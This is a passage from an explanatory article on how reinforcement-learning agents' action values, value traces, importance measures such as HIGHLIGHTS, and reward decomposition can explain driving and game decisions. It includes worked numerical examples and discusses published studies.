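# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents' actions through their estimated action values over time

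## What is an action value, and how does it decide what an agent does?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the right action. The agent receives a numerical reward after it acts, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Atari games and Go and, in simulators, to drive cars and trucks. Many such agents have an action value for every available action, which estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action now. These estimates are available at every moment of a drive or a game, and some agents use them to choose their next action, so they are an obvious place to look for an explanation of why an agent braked, for example.

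### States, rewards and returns

A program is driving a car on a motorway and closing on a slower truck. Once a second, it chooses an action, which can be to keep speed, slow down or change lane. The state is the information it uses to choose, such as the car's speed, the gap to the truck and the traffic in the next lane. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a set of probabilities over actions. After each action, the program receives a reward, calculated with a formula its designers wrote. The formula might give one point for a second of brisk progress and subtract ten for a collision.

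A single reward is a poor guide to driving. Keeping speed earns its full point this second even if the car hits the truck in the next. So the agent's training aims at the return, the sum of future rewards with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away keeps about 73% of its weight. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Kiran, Sobh and colleagues, 2020) describes agents with a low γ as myopic and those with a high γ as forward-looking. Kevin Murphy's book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) equates a discount factor of 1 − 1/T with a horizon of roughly T steps. For an agent that acts every tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 therefore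 gives a horizon of about two seconds. A collision five seconds ahead would keep only 8% of its weight in that agent's return, which could help explain why the agent braked late.

Three quantities follow from the return. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. The state value, V(s), is the expected return from s when the agent follows its policy from the start. The difference between them is the advantage:

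A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

It measures what the agent gains or loses by taking action a once and then going back to its policy. In all three, "expected" means an average over everything that could happen next, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

Q(s, slow) is the value of slowing for one step and then following the policy, not the value of crawling behind the truck for the rest of the journey. If the agent acts once a second, it can often correct a poor choice a second later, so two actions that look like very different plans may have similar values.

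### One decision behind the truck

Some invented numbers show how this works. Let γ = 0.9, and let the story end after two steps. Keeping speed earns 1 now. At the next step there is a collision with probability p, for a reward of −10, and otherwise a reward of 1. Slowing earns only 0.5 now, but the next step then brings 1 for certain. So:

Q(keep) = 1 + 0.9 × [(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10)] = 1.9 − 9.9p

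Q(slow) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4

The two are equal when 9.9p = 0.5, which puts p at just over 5%. Beyond that point slowing has the higher value.

| Chance of collision, p | Q(keep) | Q(slow) | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 1.40 | keep |
| 0.04 | 1.50 | 1.40 | keep |
| 0.06 | 1.31 | 1.40 | slow |
| 0.20 | −0.08 | 1.40 | slow |

In the last row, keeping speed still gives twice as much reward this second as slowing, and four times in five nothing bad happens. Its value is nevertheless −0.08, because the bad outcome in the fifth case outweighs everything else. An agent that picks the action with the higher value slows down and gives up half a point of immediate reward. The value margin, the difference between the two action values, is 1.48. For a policy that slows here, V is 1.4, so slowing has an advantage of 0 and keeping speed has an advantage of −1.48.

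The 5% collision risk at which this car starts to slow follows from the rewards and the discount factor. Nobody chose it directly. With γ = 0.5, the car would start to slow at about 9%, and with γ = 0 it would never slow, however likely the crash. With a collision penalty of −100 and γ still at 0.9, it would start to slow at about 0.55%.

An action value is therefore an amount of reward, in whatever units the designers chose. It can be negative, as −0.08 is, so it isn't a probability. It isn't a safety score either. In the second row of the table, the action with the higher value has a 4% chance of a crash. At the crossing point both actions are worth 1.4, though one has a 5% chance of collision and the other has none. The number 1.4 is also meaningful only within this reward scheme, since multiplying every reward by ten would multiply every action value by ten without changing how the car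 drives.

### From the Bellman equation to a trained network

Two steps are easy to add up by hand. A real drive has many more, and no one hands the agent the value of p. What makes the problem manageable is that an action value can absorb the long future through the values of the states that come next. This is the Bellman equation, here for an agent that acts as well as possible from the next step on:

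Q(s,a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) ]

The next state is s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. In words, an action is worth the reward it brings now plus the discounted worth of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. For an agent that follows some other policy, an average over that policy's choices replaces the maximum. In the truck example, keeping speed leads to one of two next states, worth 1 and −10, and the equation returns 1.9 − 9.9p.

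Q-learning turns this equation into a training rule. The agent takes an action, receives r and arrives in s′. From its current estimates it computes a target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), and then moves the old estimate part of the way towards that target:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The learning rate η (eta) sets how far the estimate moves toward each target. Suppose the true crash probability p is 0.2, but the car has been lucky so far and its estimate for keeping speed is 1.9. If it now crashes, the target is 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, and with η = 0.1 the estimate drops from 1.9 to 0.91. Each clean pass afterwards gives a target of 1.9 and raises the estimate again. Over a long run, four targets in five are 1.9 and one in five is −8, so the estimate hovers around their average of −0.08.

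The rule did not include p. The risk of collision affected the action value only through how often each target occurred, and Q-learning does not require the agent to store that risk as a separate number that someone could later read.

Values also spread backwards in time. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent in a corridor of three squares, where stepping off the far end earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns nothing, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. After the first episode, moving forward has a value of 1 in the last square and zero in the others. Its value in the middle square becomes 0.9 after the second episode, and its value in the first square becomes 0.81 after the third. A collision penalty spreads in the same way to the states that tend to precede the impact, so the value of keeping speed can fall while the truck is still some way off.

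For a corridor, a table with one entry per square and action is enough. A motorway has far too many combinations of gaps and speeds for a table, so designers use a neural network that takes in the state and outputs the estimates. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between its output and the target. Q-learning with a table provably reaches the right values, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, but this guarantee doesn't hold with a network. The target is computed from the same network that is being trained, which *Reinforcement Learning* describes as "chasing its own tail", and in bad cases the estimates grow without limit. The values read from a trained network are therefore estimates of Q and can differ from the return that would actually follow. Kiran and colleagues note that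 in the basic version of the method the estimates tend to be too high.

### DQN: the highest value is the action

Agents differ in how they use these estimates. The book chapter *Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) divides the field into value-based methods, which estimate values and derive the policy from them, and policy search, which works on the policy directly.

The deep Q-network (DQN) is a value-based method. Its network takes in the state and outputs an estimated value for each action in a single pass, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest value. During training, the agent sometimes picks a random action instead, so that it can learn the values of actions it would otherwise neglect. To stabilize learning, DQN stores past experiences in a replay memory and trains on them in random order, and it computes the training targets with a second copy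 of the network that stays frozen for long stretches.

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2018), in *Automated Speed and Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent of this type that is similar to the invented car. It drives a 16.5-metre truck and trailer on a simulated three-lane motorway among eight cars. Its state is a list of 27 numbers that give the truck's speed, whether there is a lane to its left and to its right, and each car's relative position, relative speed and lane. Once a second it chooses among six actions. Four keep the truck in its lane while it holds its speed, accelerates, brakes moderately or brakes fully, and the other two change lane. The network outputs six action values, one for each action.

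The truck receives a reward of up to 1 per second, in proportion to the distance it covers. A collision, a near collision or leaving the road subtracts 10, and a lane change subtracts 1. These rewards and penalties explain much of the driving. Behind a car travelling at 20 metres per second, the truck receives 0.8 per second, compared with 1 at its top speed of 25. Overtaking gains 0.2 per second, so it makes up for the lane-change penalty after a little over five seconds of free road. When Hoel and colleagues left out that penalty, the agent kept choosing lane changes in opposite directions, and the truck drove between two lanes.

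The discount factor was 0.99, which at one decision a second gives a horizon of about 100 seconds. An endless clean drive at top speed would have a return of 100. A collision ends the episode, and no reward follows the end of an episode. On these figures the −10 may be the smaller part of what a crash takes off an action value, and the lost driving the larger part. (To stop the agent from learning that the road ran out after 800 metres, the researchers kept the last experience of each successful episode out of the replay memory.)

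Early in training, this agent did what the γ = 0 car would do. It accelerated most of the time for the immediate reward and ran into the vehicles in front. Later it learned to brake, hold its speed and change lane when it needed to, and the final version completed all its test drives without a collision. A second version, with a plainer network, still collided in 14% of its test drives. The reward, actions and traffic were the same for both, so the true values of the best possible driving were the same too. The two versions differed in how well their networks had learned to estimate those values.

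### Actor-critic: one function acts, another evaluates

An agent can easily pick the highest of six action values, but picking the best steering angle from a continuous range is harder because there is no finite list of outputs to compare. This is one reason for the other common design, the actor-critic agent, which Buffet and colleagues class as policy search guided by a learned value. It has two learned functions, usually two neural networks or two outputs of a shared one. The actor is the policy, which takes in the state and outputs an action or probabilities over actions. The critic estimates values, and training uses those estimates to correct the actor.

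In a common version the critic estimates only V, and the correction after each step is:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the reward plus the discounted value of the state the agent reached, minus the value of the state it started in. If δ is positive, the action turned out better than the critic's estimate, and training makes the actor more likely to choose it in similar states. If δ is negative, training makes it less likely. In the truck example with p = 0.2, an actor that almost always slows has a V close to 1.4. When it keeps speed without crashing, δ = 1 + 0.9 − 1.4 = 0.5. When it keeps speed and crashes, δ = 1 − 9 − 1.4 = −9.4. The first outcome is four times as likely as the second, so the average δ is −1.48, which is the advantage of keeping speed from the worked example. A single δ is a very noisy sample of the advantage, and here most samples for keeping speed are positive although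 the advantage is negative.

The type of critic affects how an actor-critic agent can be explained. A critic that estimates only V gives one number for the whole situation behind the truck, with no separate values for keeping speed and slowing. Other actor-critic methods, including DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) and soft actor-critic, train a critic that estimates Q(s,a), which can be used to estimate what a different action would have been worth. The actor still chooses the action, though, and after training it can do so without the critic. An actor-critic agent can therefore hold its speed even when its critic's estimate for slowing is the highest, whereas a DQN agent would slow because its rule is to take the action with the highest estimate.

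## How does a record of action values over time explain slowing or a lane change?

A DQN agent doesn't need its action values after it chooses an action, but a researcher can save them as a value trace, a record of the agent's estimates at successive moments of an episode. The trace and a video of the road can together show when the value of slowing became higher than the value of keeping speed, which of the two values had changed, and what was happening in the traffic at the time.

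### From a log to an explanation

The log needs one row per decision, with the time, the state, the value of every action, the action the agent took and the reward that followed. The values of the rejected actions are needed because the chosen action's value alone can't show why the agent preferred it. Random exploration should be off, since the values can't explain a lane change that was chosen at random.

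The rows then have to be matched to the scene, which is fiddly because agents and simulators often run at different rates. One agent described below chooses an action once a second in a simulator that updates fifteen times a second. Each row of its log therefore covers fifteen frames of video, and only the frames the agent had received when it chose can explain the choice. *Why?* (2021) presents a display that matches action values to states. It draws the states of an episode in order and, next to each state, a small rectangle for every available action, coloured by the action's value.

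Next, the researcher calculates the margins between action values. To explain slowing, they subtract the value of slowing from the value of keeping speed. If those are the only two actions, the agent switches between them wherever the margin changes sign. If there are more, the researcher compares the chosen action with the one that has the next-highest value, and also with whichever action the question names. Finally, the researcher looks for what changed in the scene just before each switch.

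Suppose the invented car makes five separate decisions behind a truck. Each is the same two-step problem as before, but with a different chance of collision, p. Slowing is always worth 1.4, and keeping speed is worth 1.9 − 9.9p.

| Decision | Scene | p | Q(keep) | Q(slow) | Margin (keep − slow) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Truck far ahead | 0.01 | 1.801 | 1.4 | 0.401 | keep |
| 2 | Gap closing | 0.03 | 1.603 | 1.4 | 0.203 | keep |
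| 3 | Truck brakes gently | 0.06 | 1.306 | 1.4 | −0.094 | slow |
| 4 | Truck brakes hard | 0.20 | −0.08 | 1.4 | −1.48 | slow |
| 5 | Truck pulls away | 0.02 | 1.702 | 1.4 | 0.302 | keep |

A real log would have no column for p, because the network never outputs it. The margin changes sign twice, so the car starts slowing at the third decision and goes back to keeping speed at the fifth. Q(slow) stayed the same both times, so the car slowed because the value of keeping speed fell. An explanation of the first switch could read: "The truck braked, which lowered the value of keeping speed from 1.603 to 1.306, below the 1.4 for slowing."

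The numbers in that sentence come from the log, but the claim that the truck's braking changed the values is an inference from timing. If it had started to rain in the same second, the trace would not show which event caused the change. To find out, the researcher would have to recompute the values for a scene with the rain but without the braking.

The largest change in the table is also a poor guide to the decision. Q(keep) falls by 1.386 between the third and fourth decisions, far more than at any other point before the truck pulls away, but the car's behaviour stays the same. Its behaviour had already changed because of the preceding drop, which was only 0.297.

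### Level and margin

The state value V(s) is the same for every action, so subtracting one action value from another leaves only the difference between their advantages:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = A(s,a) − A(s,b)

The level of a trace, or how high its values are overall, shows how well the agent expects to do from that point on. The margin between two actions' values shows how much the choice between them matters. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value responds only to the margin, so it would behave exactly the same if every action's value fell by 0.5 because the traffic ahead had thickened.

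Either the level or the margin can change while the other stays the same. In the table, V is the higher of the two action values at each decision: 1.801, 1.603, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.702. Between the third and fourth decisions, the risk of keeping speed more than triples and the margin grows from 0.094 to 1.48, but V stays at 1.4 because the car can avoid all the extra risk by slowing. Someone with access only to V, as with many actor-critic agents, would see no change at the fourth decision, which is the most dangerous moment of the drive.

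The reverse happens in some values that Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Single-step Options for Adversary Driving*, published for a DQN. Their simulated car starts in the leftmost of four lanes and has to reach the rightmost one. There are 19 vehicles around it, and seven of them change lane at random without checking whether there is room. Reaching the right-hand lane earns 10, a collision costs 10, coming too close to another vehicle costs 1, and almost every other step costs 0.001. The agent chooses an action every 16 milliseconds. These are its values at four sampled moments:

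| Moment | Accelerate | No action | Decelerate | Switch right | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.851 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.844 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 1.030 | 1.042 | 1.043 | 1.036 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 1.421 | 1.416 | 1.406 | 1.418 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 1.316 | 1.324 | 1.334 | 1.319 | 0.010 |

The highest action value rises by 0.57, from 0.851 at the first moment to 1.421 at the third. Within any one moment, the values of the best and worst actions differ by at most 0.022.

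The discount factor of 0.99 can account for most of the difference in level. If the car were certain to reach the right-hand lane in 3.9 seconds, the reward of 10 would be worth about 0.85 now, compared with about 1.42 if it were certain to arrive in 3.1 seconds. The third moment may be a little nearer the goal, or a little safer. The margins are tiny because the action values reflect a different choice for only one 16-millisecond step, and the car loses very little by decelerating for that long.

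Sakib and colleagues explain the first moment by pointing out that accelerating had the highest value. That is correct, and for a DQN it is also how the choice came about. But at the second moment decelerating beat doing nothing by 0.001, and a slightly different network could easily have ranked them the other way round. It would be misleading to tell a passenger that the car had a strong reason to slow down. (Their main agent also had a fifth option, which was to follow the suggestion of a rule-based planner. The published values leave it out, so the closest rival may have been closer still.)

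### News and reward already collected

Researchers have plotted values over time since the first DQN agents. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) plots the estimated value during a short stretch of Seaquest, a submarine shooting game. The value rose when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell after the enemy was gone. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015), published in *Nature*, adds Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, the value climbed as the agent was about to open a hole in the wall of bricks, because a ball that gets above the wall clears many bricks without further help. For Pong, the paper plots the value of each action separately. All the actions had similar values while the ball was far away, but as it neared the paddle, the value of moving down dropped sharply while the value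 of moving up stayed high.

Only the Pong trace shows a growing gap between the values of different actions. The Seaquest and Breakout traces show levels, which are easy to misread. The Seaquest trace falls at the end because the torpedo has hit its target, and the estimate, which covers only future points, no longer includes the points for that hit. A reader could mistake this fall for a setback.

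The temporal-difference error separates these two cases. It is the correction δ that trains an actor-critic agent, and it works just as well for reading a trace:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

For a DQN, V is the highest action value in each state. If δ is zero, the step matched the agent's estimate, even if V changed a lot.

The five decisions in the table can't illustrate this because none leads into the next, but a single decision can. When the invented car slows, V(now) is 1.4. The car collects a reward of 0.5 and reaches a state worth 1. The value has fallen by 0.4, yet δ = 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 − 1.4 = 0, so the car has learned nothing new. Now suppose it keeps its speed with p = 0.03, when V(now) is 1.603. If it gets through, δ = 1 + 0.9 − 1.603 = 0.297. Although nothing visible happened, δ is positive because the estimate had allowed for a collision that didn't occur. If the car crashes, δ =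 1 − 9 − 1.603 = −9.603. The two values of δ average to zero when weighted by their probabilities, as they should when the value estimates are accurate.

Neuroscientists have found a similar signal in the brain. In *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a PFC-Inspired Reservoir Model*, Nakamura and Katori (2026) cite a 1997 finding by Schultz and colleagues that dopamine neurons in monkeys respond to the difference between actual and predicted reward rather than to the reward itself. Researchers came to interpret that difference as a temporal-difference error.

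A spike in δ is worth checking against the video. Something unexpected may have happened, such as a car cutting in or a gap opening, or the agent's earlier estimate may have been wrong. One drive isn't enough to tell which. If δ is negative on average across repeated passes through the same junction, the agent's value estimates for the approach are too high.

A spike in δ can also occur without a change of action. In the truck example, the clean pass produces a δ of 0.297 after the agent has made its choice. δ shows when the agent's prospects changed, but readers still need the margin to see whether that change affected what the agent did.

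### HIGHLIGHTS: picking the moments to look at

An hour of driving at one decision a second produces 3,600 rows, and most of them are dull. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed a rule for choosing the moments to show a person. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst action values:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

Important states are those in which a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward. This measure of importance had already proved useful in research on when one learning agent should advise another.

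The algorithm runs the agent through a series of simulations and keeps a short list of the most important states. When a new state has a larger gap than the least important one on the list, the new state replaces that one. Each entry becomes a short clip, because a viewer learns very little from one frame. In their experiments, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations and kept five clips. Each clip had 40 states, with ten after the important state and the rest leading up to it. The algorithm ignored the 50 states after each pick to keep clips from overlapping.

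The HIGHLIGHTS experiment used three versions of an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. They scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people watched clips from two of the agents at a time, with the score hidden, and picked the one they would want to play on their behalf. The odds of picking the better agent were about 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with clips from the start of play, and about 2.4 times higher than with random clips. So choosing moments by the gap between action values does help people compare agents. The experiment didn't test whether those moments explain any single action.

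The rule works less well for finding when a car began to slow. Applied to the truck table, it gives importances of 0.401, 0.203, 0.094, 1.48 and 0.302. The fourth decision ranks highest, and the third, where the car switched to slowing, ranks lowest. This will happen often, since two actions have to pass through nearly equal values for one to overtake the other. HIGHLIGHTS finds the moments when a mistake would matter most, so a researcher who wants the switches has to search for changes of sign in the difference between the action values. The clips help a little, because most of each clip shows what came before the important state and may well include the switch.

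Using the worst action causes a different problem. When a truck drives steadily next to a car in the neighbouring lane, changing into that lane would cause a crash. The worst action value is therefore very low, and the state counts as important for every second they travel side by side, even though no decision is taking place. Amir and Amir acknowledge this, and note that the measure may not make sense where there are many possible actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example from a small Pac-Man game. In a version where Pac-Man only has to eat, the most important squares are the ones directly beside the food, because moving away from it would be a bad mistake, even though the right move there is obvious.

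Other researchers have changed the measure. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses the gap between the best and second-best actions, so the crash with the truck alongside doesn't affect the result as long as two sensible actions remain. *Why?* calls a state critical if a random action would earn much less than the best one. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues for looking beyond value differences because people also need to see what an agent can't do. The original rule is still in use. *From Actions to Words* (2025), for example, uses HIGHLIGHTS clips as the baseline in its user study.

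Importance is calculated from the agent's own estimates, so it also depends on how well the agent has learned. Amir and Amir point out that a poor agent may fail to recognise the states that people would consider important. A car that has never learned that cyclists matter would have nearly equal values for braking and not braking beside one, and no choice of formula would pick out that moment.

A version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, designed to increase variety, compares each new state with the most similar one already on the list and replaces that one if the new state is more important. A less important but unusual situation can therefore stay on the list. In a second experiment, with 48 people, this version helped participants tell apart the two weakest agents, which was the hardest comparison.

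### Slowing at an intersection

Doroudian and Taghavifar (2024), in *CLIP-RLDrive*, published a record of action values that looks like a clear example of a car slowing for traffic. They trained a DQN to turn left at a simulated four-way intersection without traffic lights. The car follows a fixed path, and once a second the agent chooses whether to go slower, hold its speed or go faster. At the start of the episode, going faster has a higher value than slowing. The value of slowing rises as the car approaches the intersection, and the value of going faster rises again once the car is through. A separate plot of the car's speed fits this pattern, with the car braking on the approach and accelerating once the road is clear. Doroudian and Taghavifar conclude that the policy recognises the need to slow down for safety.

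Another explanation is possible because of how the agent was rewarded. The basic rewards were 1 for an efficient speed, −5 for a collision and 2 for reaching the destination. The researchers added a bonus from CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers that can be compared to measure how well they match. They adapted CLIP with 500 images of the intersection, each paired with a one-sentence driving instruction. During the agent's training, CLIP suggested one of the three actions based on the current image. If the agent had taken that action, it received a bonus of 1.2 times the similarity between image and text, up to a maximum of 1.2. Otherwise, it received only the basic reward.

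The value of slowing could therefore rise near the intersection because a collision had become more likely, or because CLIP tends to suggest slowing there. Both would produce the same curve at the same place on the road. If the invented car received a small bonus of 0.5 for slowing, Q(slow) would be 1.9, equal to the value of keeping speed with no risk of collision. With any larger bonus, the car would slow behind a truck that posed no danger.

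The bonus certainly changed the driving. These are the shares of test drives that ended in a collision, over 100 drives for each setting:

| Other vehicles at the start | DQN with the CLIP bonus | DQN without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 30% |
| 3 | 16% | 44% |
| 6 | 28% | 50% |

The agent plausibly learned caution from CLIP's bonus. The instructions describe sensible driving, so an agent rewarded for following them may learn to avoid collisions after far fewer crashes. Both caution and agreement with CLIP could therefore explain the agent's choice, but the trace can't show how much each contributed. It would be useful to compare a trace from the agent without the bonus on the same approach, but splitting each action value into the parts that come from each reward would answer the question more directly.

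Even the agent with the bonus crashed in more than a quarter of its drives among six vehicles. Doroudian and Taghavifar describe a rise in the value of slowing, but a DQN brakes only once that value is higher than the values of the other actions. The value of slowing can rise at the right place but too late, or by too little to overtake the value of going faster.

### Changing lane

Sakib and colleagues also plotted the value of switching right as their agent's car moved past a gap between two vehicles in the next lane. The value is highest near the middle of the gap, about when a good driver would switch, and low at both ends, where switching would lead to a collision. The researchers suggest that such plots could illustrate detailed driving knowledge that depends on the distances and speeds of other vehicles. In hostile traffic, the agent collided in 2.1% of its test drives and reached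 the right-hand lane in 85.0%. Three people using a steering wheel and pedals averaged 16.0% and 79.2% on the same task.

The plot covers only one action, though, so it doesn't show how that action's value compares with the others. The middle of the gap may be a good place to be whatever the car does in the next 16 milliseconds, because it can still change lanes a moment later. The values of accelerating and of doing nothing would then peak there too. The four sampled moments suggest that this is likely, since the action values rise and fall almost together across them. The plot supports the claim that the agent has learned where gaps are. Explaining why it switched at one moment and not half a second earlier would require the difference between the value of switching and the highest value among the other actions.

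Pang, Wang and Li (2024), in *Large Language Model guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making*, plotted the estimated values of all the actions together. The agent's car starts in the leftmost of four lanes, among 30 other vehicles, and has to reach a point 500 metres ahead in the rightmost lane. It can change lane in either direction, hold its speed, accelerate or decelerate. In one test drive, changing to the right had the highest value at steps 19, 30 and 39, when the lane to the right was relatively clear. The researchers also gave the same situations to a driving expert built on a large language model, ChatGPT-4o. They report that the agent's choice matched the expert's at every step of the drive, including those three.

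This would be strong support for the agent's choices if the expert were independent, but the same expert had guided its training. It proposed an action at every training step. In some training episodes it also took over when a safety check found the agent's own action hazardous. And it entered into the values themselves, because the critic's training targets use this state value:

V(s′) = E[Q(s′,a′) − λc]

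Here c measures how far the agent's policy differs from the expert's, and λ is a weight that grows when the difference exceeds a set tolerance. The values in the plot are therefore estimates of future reward minus a penalty for disagreeing with the expert. Agreement during the test shows that the guidance worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the lane changes were wise. The results of 50 test drives without the expert's help are better evidence. The agent reached its target in 90% of them and collided in 10%, while a comparable agent trained without guidance reached the target in only 8%.

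Besides rewarding the car for reaching the target, the reward function rewards it for steering right and penalises it for steering left. This helps explain why a right lane change is attractive throughout the drive, but not its timing, because the reward for steering right is available at every step. The clear lane could explain the timing, but only if the lane was less clear when the car stayed where it was. Pang and colleagues show the traffic at steps 19, 30 and 39, when the car changed lane. Pictures from steps 18 and 29, when it didn't, would have been just as informative.

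The researchers normalised the action values, so the plot shows which action ranked highest but not how much reward separated it from the others. A lane change valued 0.001 above the next-best action can look as decisive as one valued 1 above it. Also, the agent is an actor-critic, so its actor need not choose the action that ranks highest in the plot, although Pang and colleagues write that it selects the action with the highest Q-value.

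Each of these driving traces comes from a single drive or a few moments that the researchers chose to show. A recent study outside driving suggests a more reliable method. Nakamura and Katori simulated a network, loosely modelled on the prefrontal cortex, that had to remember where a target had been on a five-by-five grid and move towards it whenever a signal permitted. They built 100 such networks, each with and without a mechanism that briefly strengthens or weakens connections after use, and compared differences between action values at successive opportunities to move. With the mechanism, information about the target still affected the action values late in the task. A driving researcher could similarly record a few hundred approaches to one intersection, align them by distance from the junction, and average the difference in value between slowing and going faster. The average would show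 whether the switch to slowing is a regular feature of the agent's driving or is specific to the published episode.

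## Which goal makes one action worth more than another?

Averaging the margin over hundreds of approaches would show where a car usually switches to slowing, but not what it gains by slowing there. An action value adds up every reward the designers wrote, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes. At p = 0.06, the invented car's value for keeping speed behind the truck is 1.306. Suppose a second car's designers left out the collision penalty. Keeping speed earns this car 1 now, but then it gets stuck in a queue, where its expected next reward is only 0.34. Its value for keeping speed is 1 + 0.9 × 0.34, which is also 1.306. If slowing is worth 1.4 to both cars, their action values favor slowing by the same margin, even though the first car avoids a crash and the second avoids a queue.

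Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give a similar example from a racing game. When the agent swerves, its action values don't show whether it did so to get closer to the goal or to avoid the penalty for hitting an obstacle. They solve this by keeping the rewards separate during training, so that each action has one value per reward as well as a total.

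### One value for each reward

In reward decomposition, the designers list the rewards separately, for example progress and collision. For each reward c, the agent learns Q_c(s,a), the expected return from that reward alone if the agent takes action a and then follows its policy. The total is the sum of the parts:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

The parts add up to the action's total value because a return is a sum over time, and the reward at each moment is itself a sum of separate rewards. The order of the two sums doesn't matter, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. This works for any policy, as long as every part uses the same policy and discount factor. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total.

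For the car behind the truck at p = 0.06, the parts are:

| Action | Progress | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1.846 | −0.54 | 1.306 |
| Slow | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

The second car would have 1.306 under progress and nothing under collision, so the two cars no longer look alike.

The progress value of keeping speed is 1.846, although a car that was certain to get through would earn 1.9. The difference of 0.054 comes from the progress the car loses if it crashes. The columns divide value by reward rather than by event, so the collision column holds only the crash penalty, and the rest of the loss from a crash falls under progress. That share is small in this example, but it could be most of the loss in the truck simulation by Hoel and colleagues. If someone split that agent's values, braking to avoid a crash might show up mainly as a gain in progress, and a reader would have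 to work out that the gain came from avoiding the crash.

### Why the parts need the same future

Researchers had split rewards before, mostly to speed up learning. In the hybrid reward architecture of van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, each reward has its own output, or head, on a shared network. The agent adds up the heads and takes the action with the highest sum, as in reward decomposition. The difference lies in the training target for each head:

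r_c + γ max Q_c(s′,a′)

Each head takes the maximum over its own values, so its value is the return the agent would get if it pursued only that head's reward from the next step on. The agent can't do this for every reward at once.

Suppose the car has one decision left. Keeping speed brings an expected 0.94 in progress and −0.6 in collision penalties, for a total of 0.34. Slowing brings an expected 0.5 in progress and no collision penalty, for a total of 0.5. Slowing is the better action, so the state is worth 0.5. In the hybrid architecture, the progress head's value is based on keeping speed (0.94), while the collision head's value is based on slowing (0). These add up to 0.94, which is more than the car can expect from either action. In general, the sum of the separate maximums is at least as large as the maximum of the sum, so these totals tend to be too high.

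van Seijen and colleagues state openly that their total differs from the true optimal value and that the resulting policy is generally not optimal. They accepted this because the simpler values were easier to learn. In one of their tests, an agent collected five fruits placed at random among ten possible locations on a grid, with one head for each location. It learned clearly better than a DQN with the same network.

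The mismatch matters more for explanation. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained the hybrid architecture on Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, where reaching the treasure ends the episode. In the cell directly below a treasure worth 15, the agent should go up. Instead it kept going right into the wall until the episode ran out. The separate values showed that, for going right, the treasure head still included the treasure and the gold head still included a trip to the gold. Going up would end the episode, so its value included only the treasure. Going right therefore had the higher total, and since it left the agent in the same cell, the agent chose it again at each step.

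The method that Juozapaitis and colleagues used for explanation, decomposed reward Q-learning, changes one thing. It first finds the next action with the highest total, a⁺, and then trains every part on that same action:

Q_c(s,a) ← Q_c(s,a) + η [ r_c + γQ_c(s′,a⁺) − Q_c(s,a) ]

In the one-decision example, a⁺ is slowing, so progress is worth 0.5, collision is worth 0, and the total is 0.5, which is correct. For agents that store their values in a table, the researchers proved that each part converges to its true value under the best policy, given the usual conditions on exploration and learning rate. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in Cliffworld they could calculate the true parts and compare the learned ones against them. The network version of their method had almost no error by the end, while the hybrid architecture's error stayed large. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning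 for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares the hybrid rule with the rule from another method, RD², which also picks the next action by the total.

Separate predictions for each reward can sum exactly to a total value and still describe behaviour the agent won't follow. Van Seijen and colleagues also trained their heads to predict what would happen if all later actions were random. Those heads sum exactly to the total value of random behaviour, and the agent collected fruit best when it used them. As an explanation, though, they would show what each reward contributes if the agent moves at random, which it doesn't. Juozapaitis and colleagues raise a milder form of this objection to SARSA, a training method whose values account for the random actions an agent takes while exploring. The values still account for those actions after training, when the agent has stopped exploring.

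### From separate values to reasons

Once the parts are available, a contrastive explanation takes one subtraction per reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues define the reward difference explanation (RDX) of action a over action b as the list of differences

Δ_c = Q_c(s,a) − Q_c(s,b)

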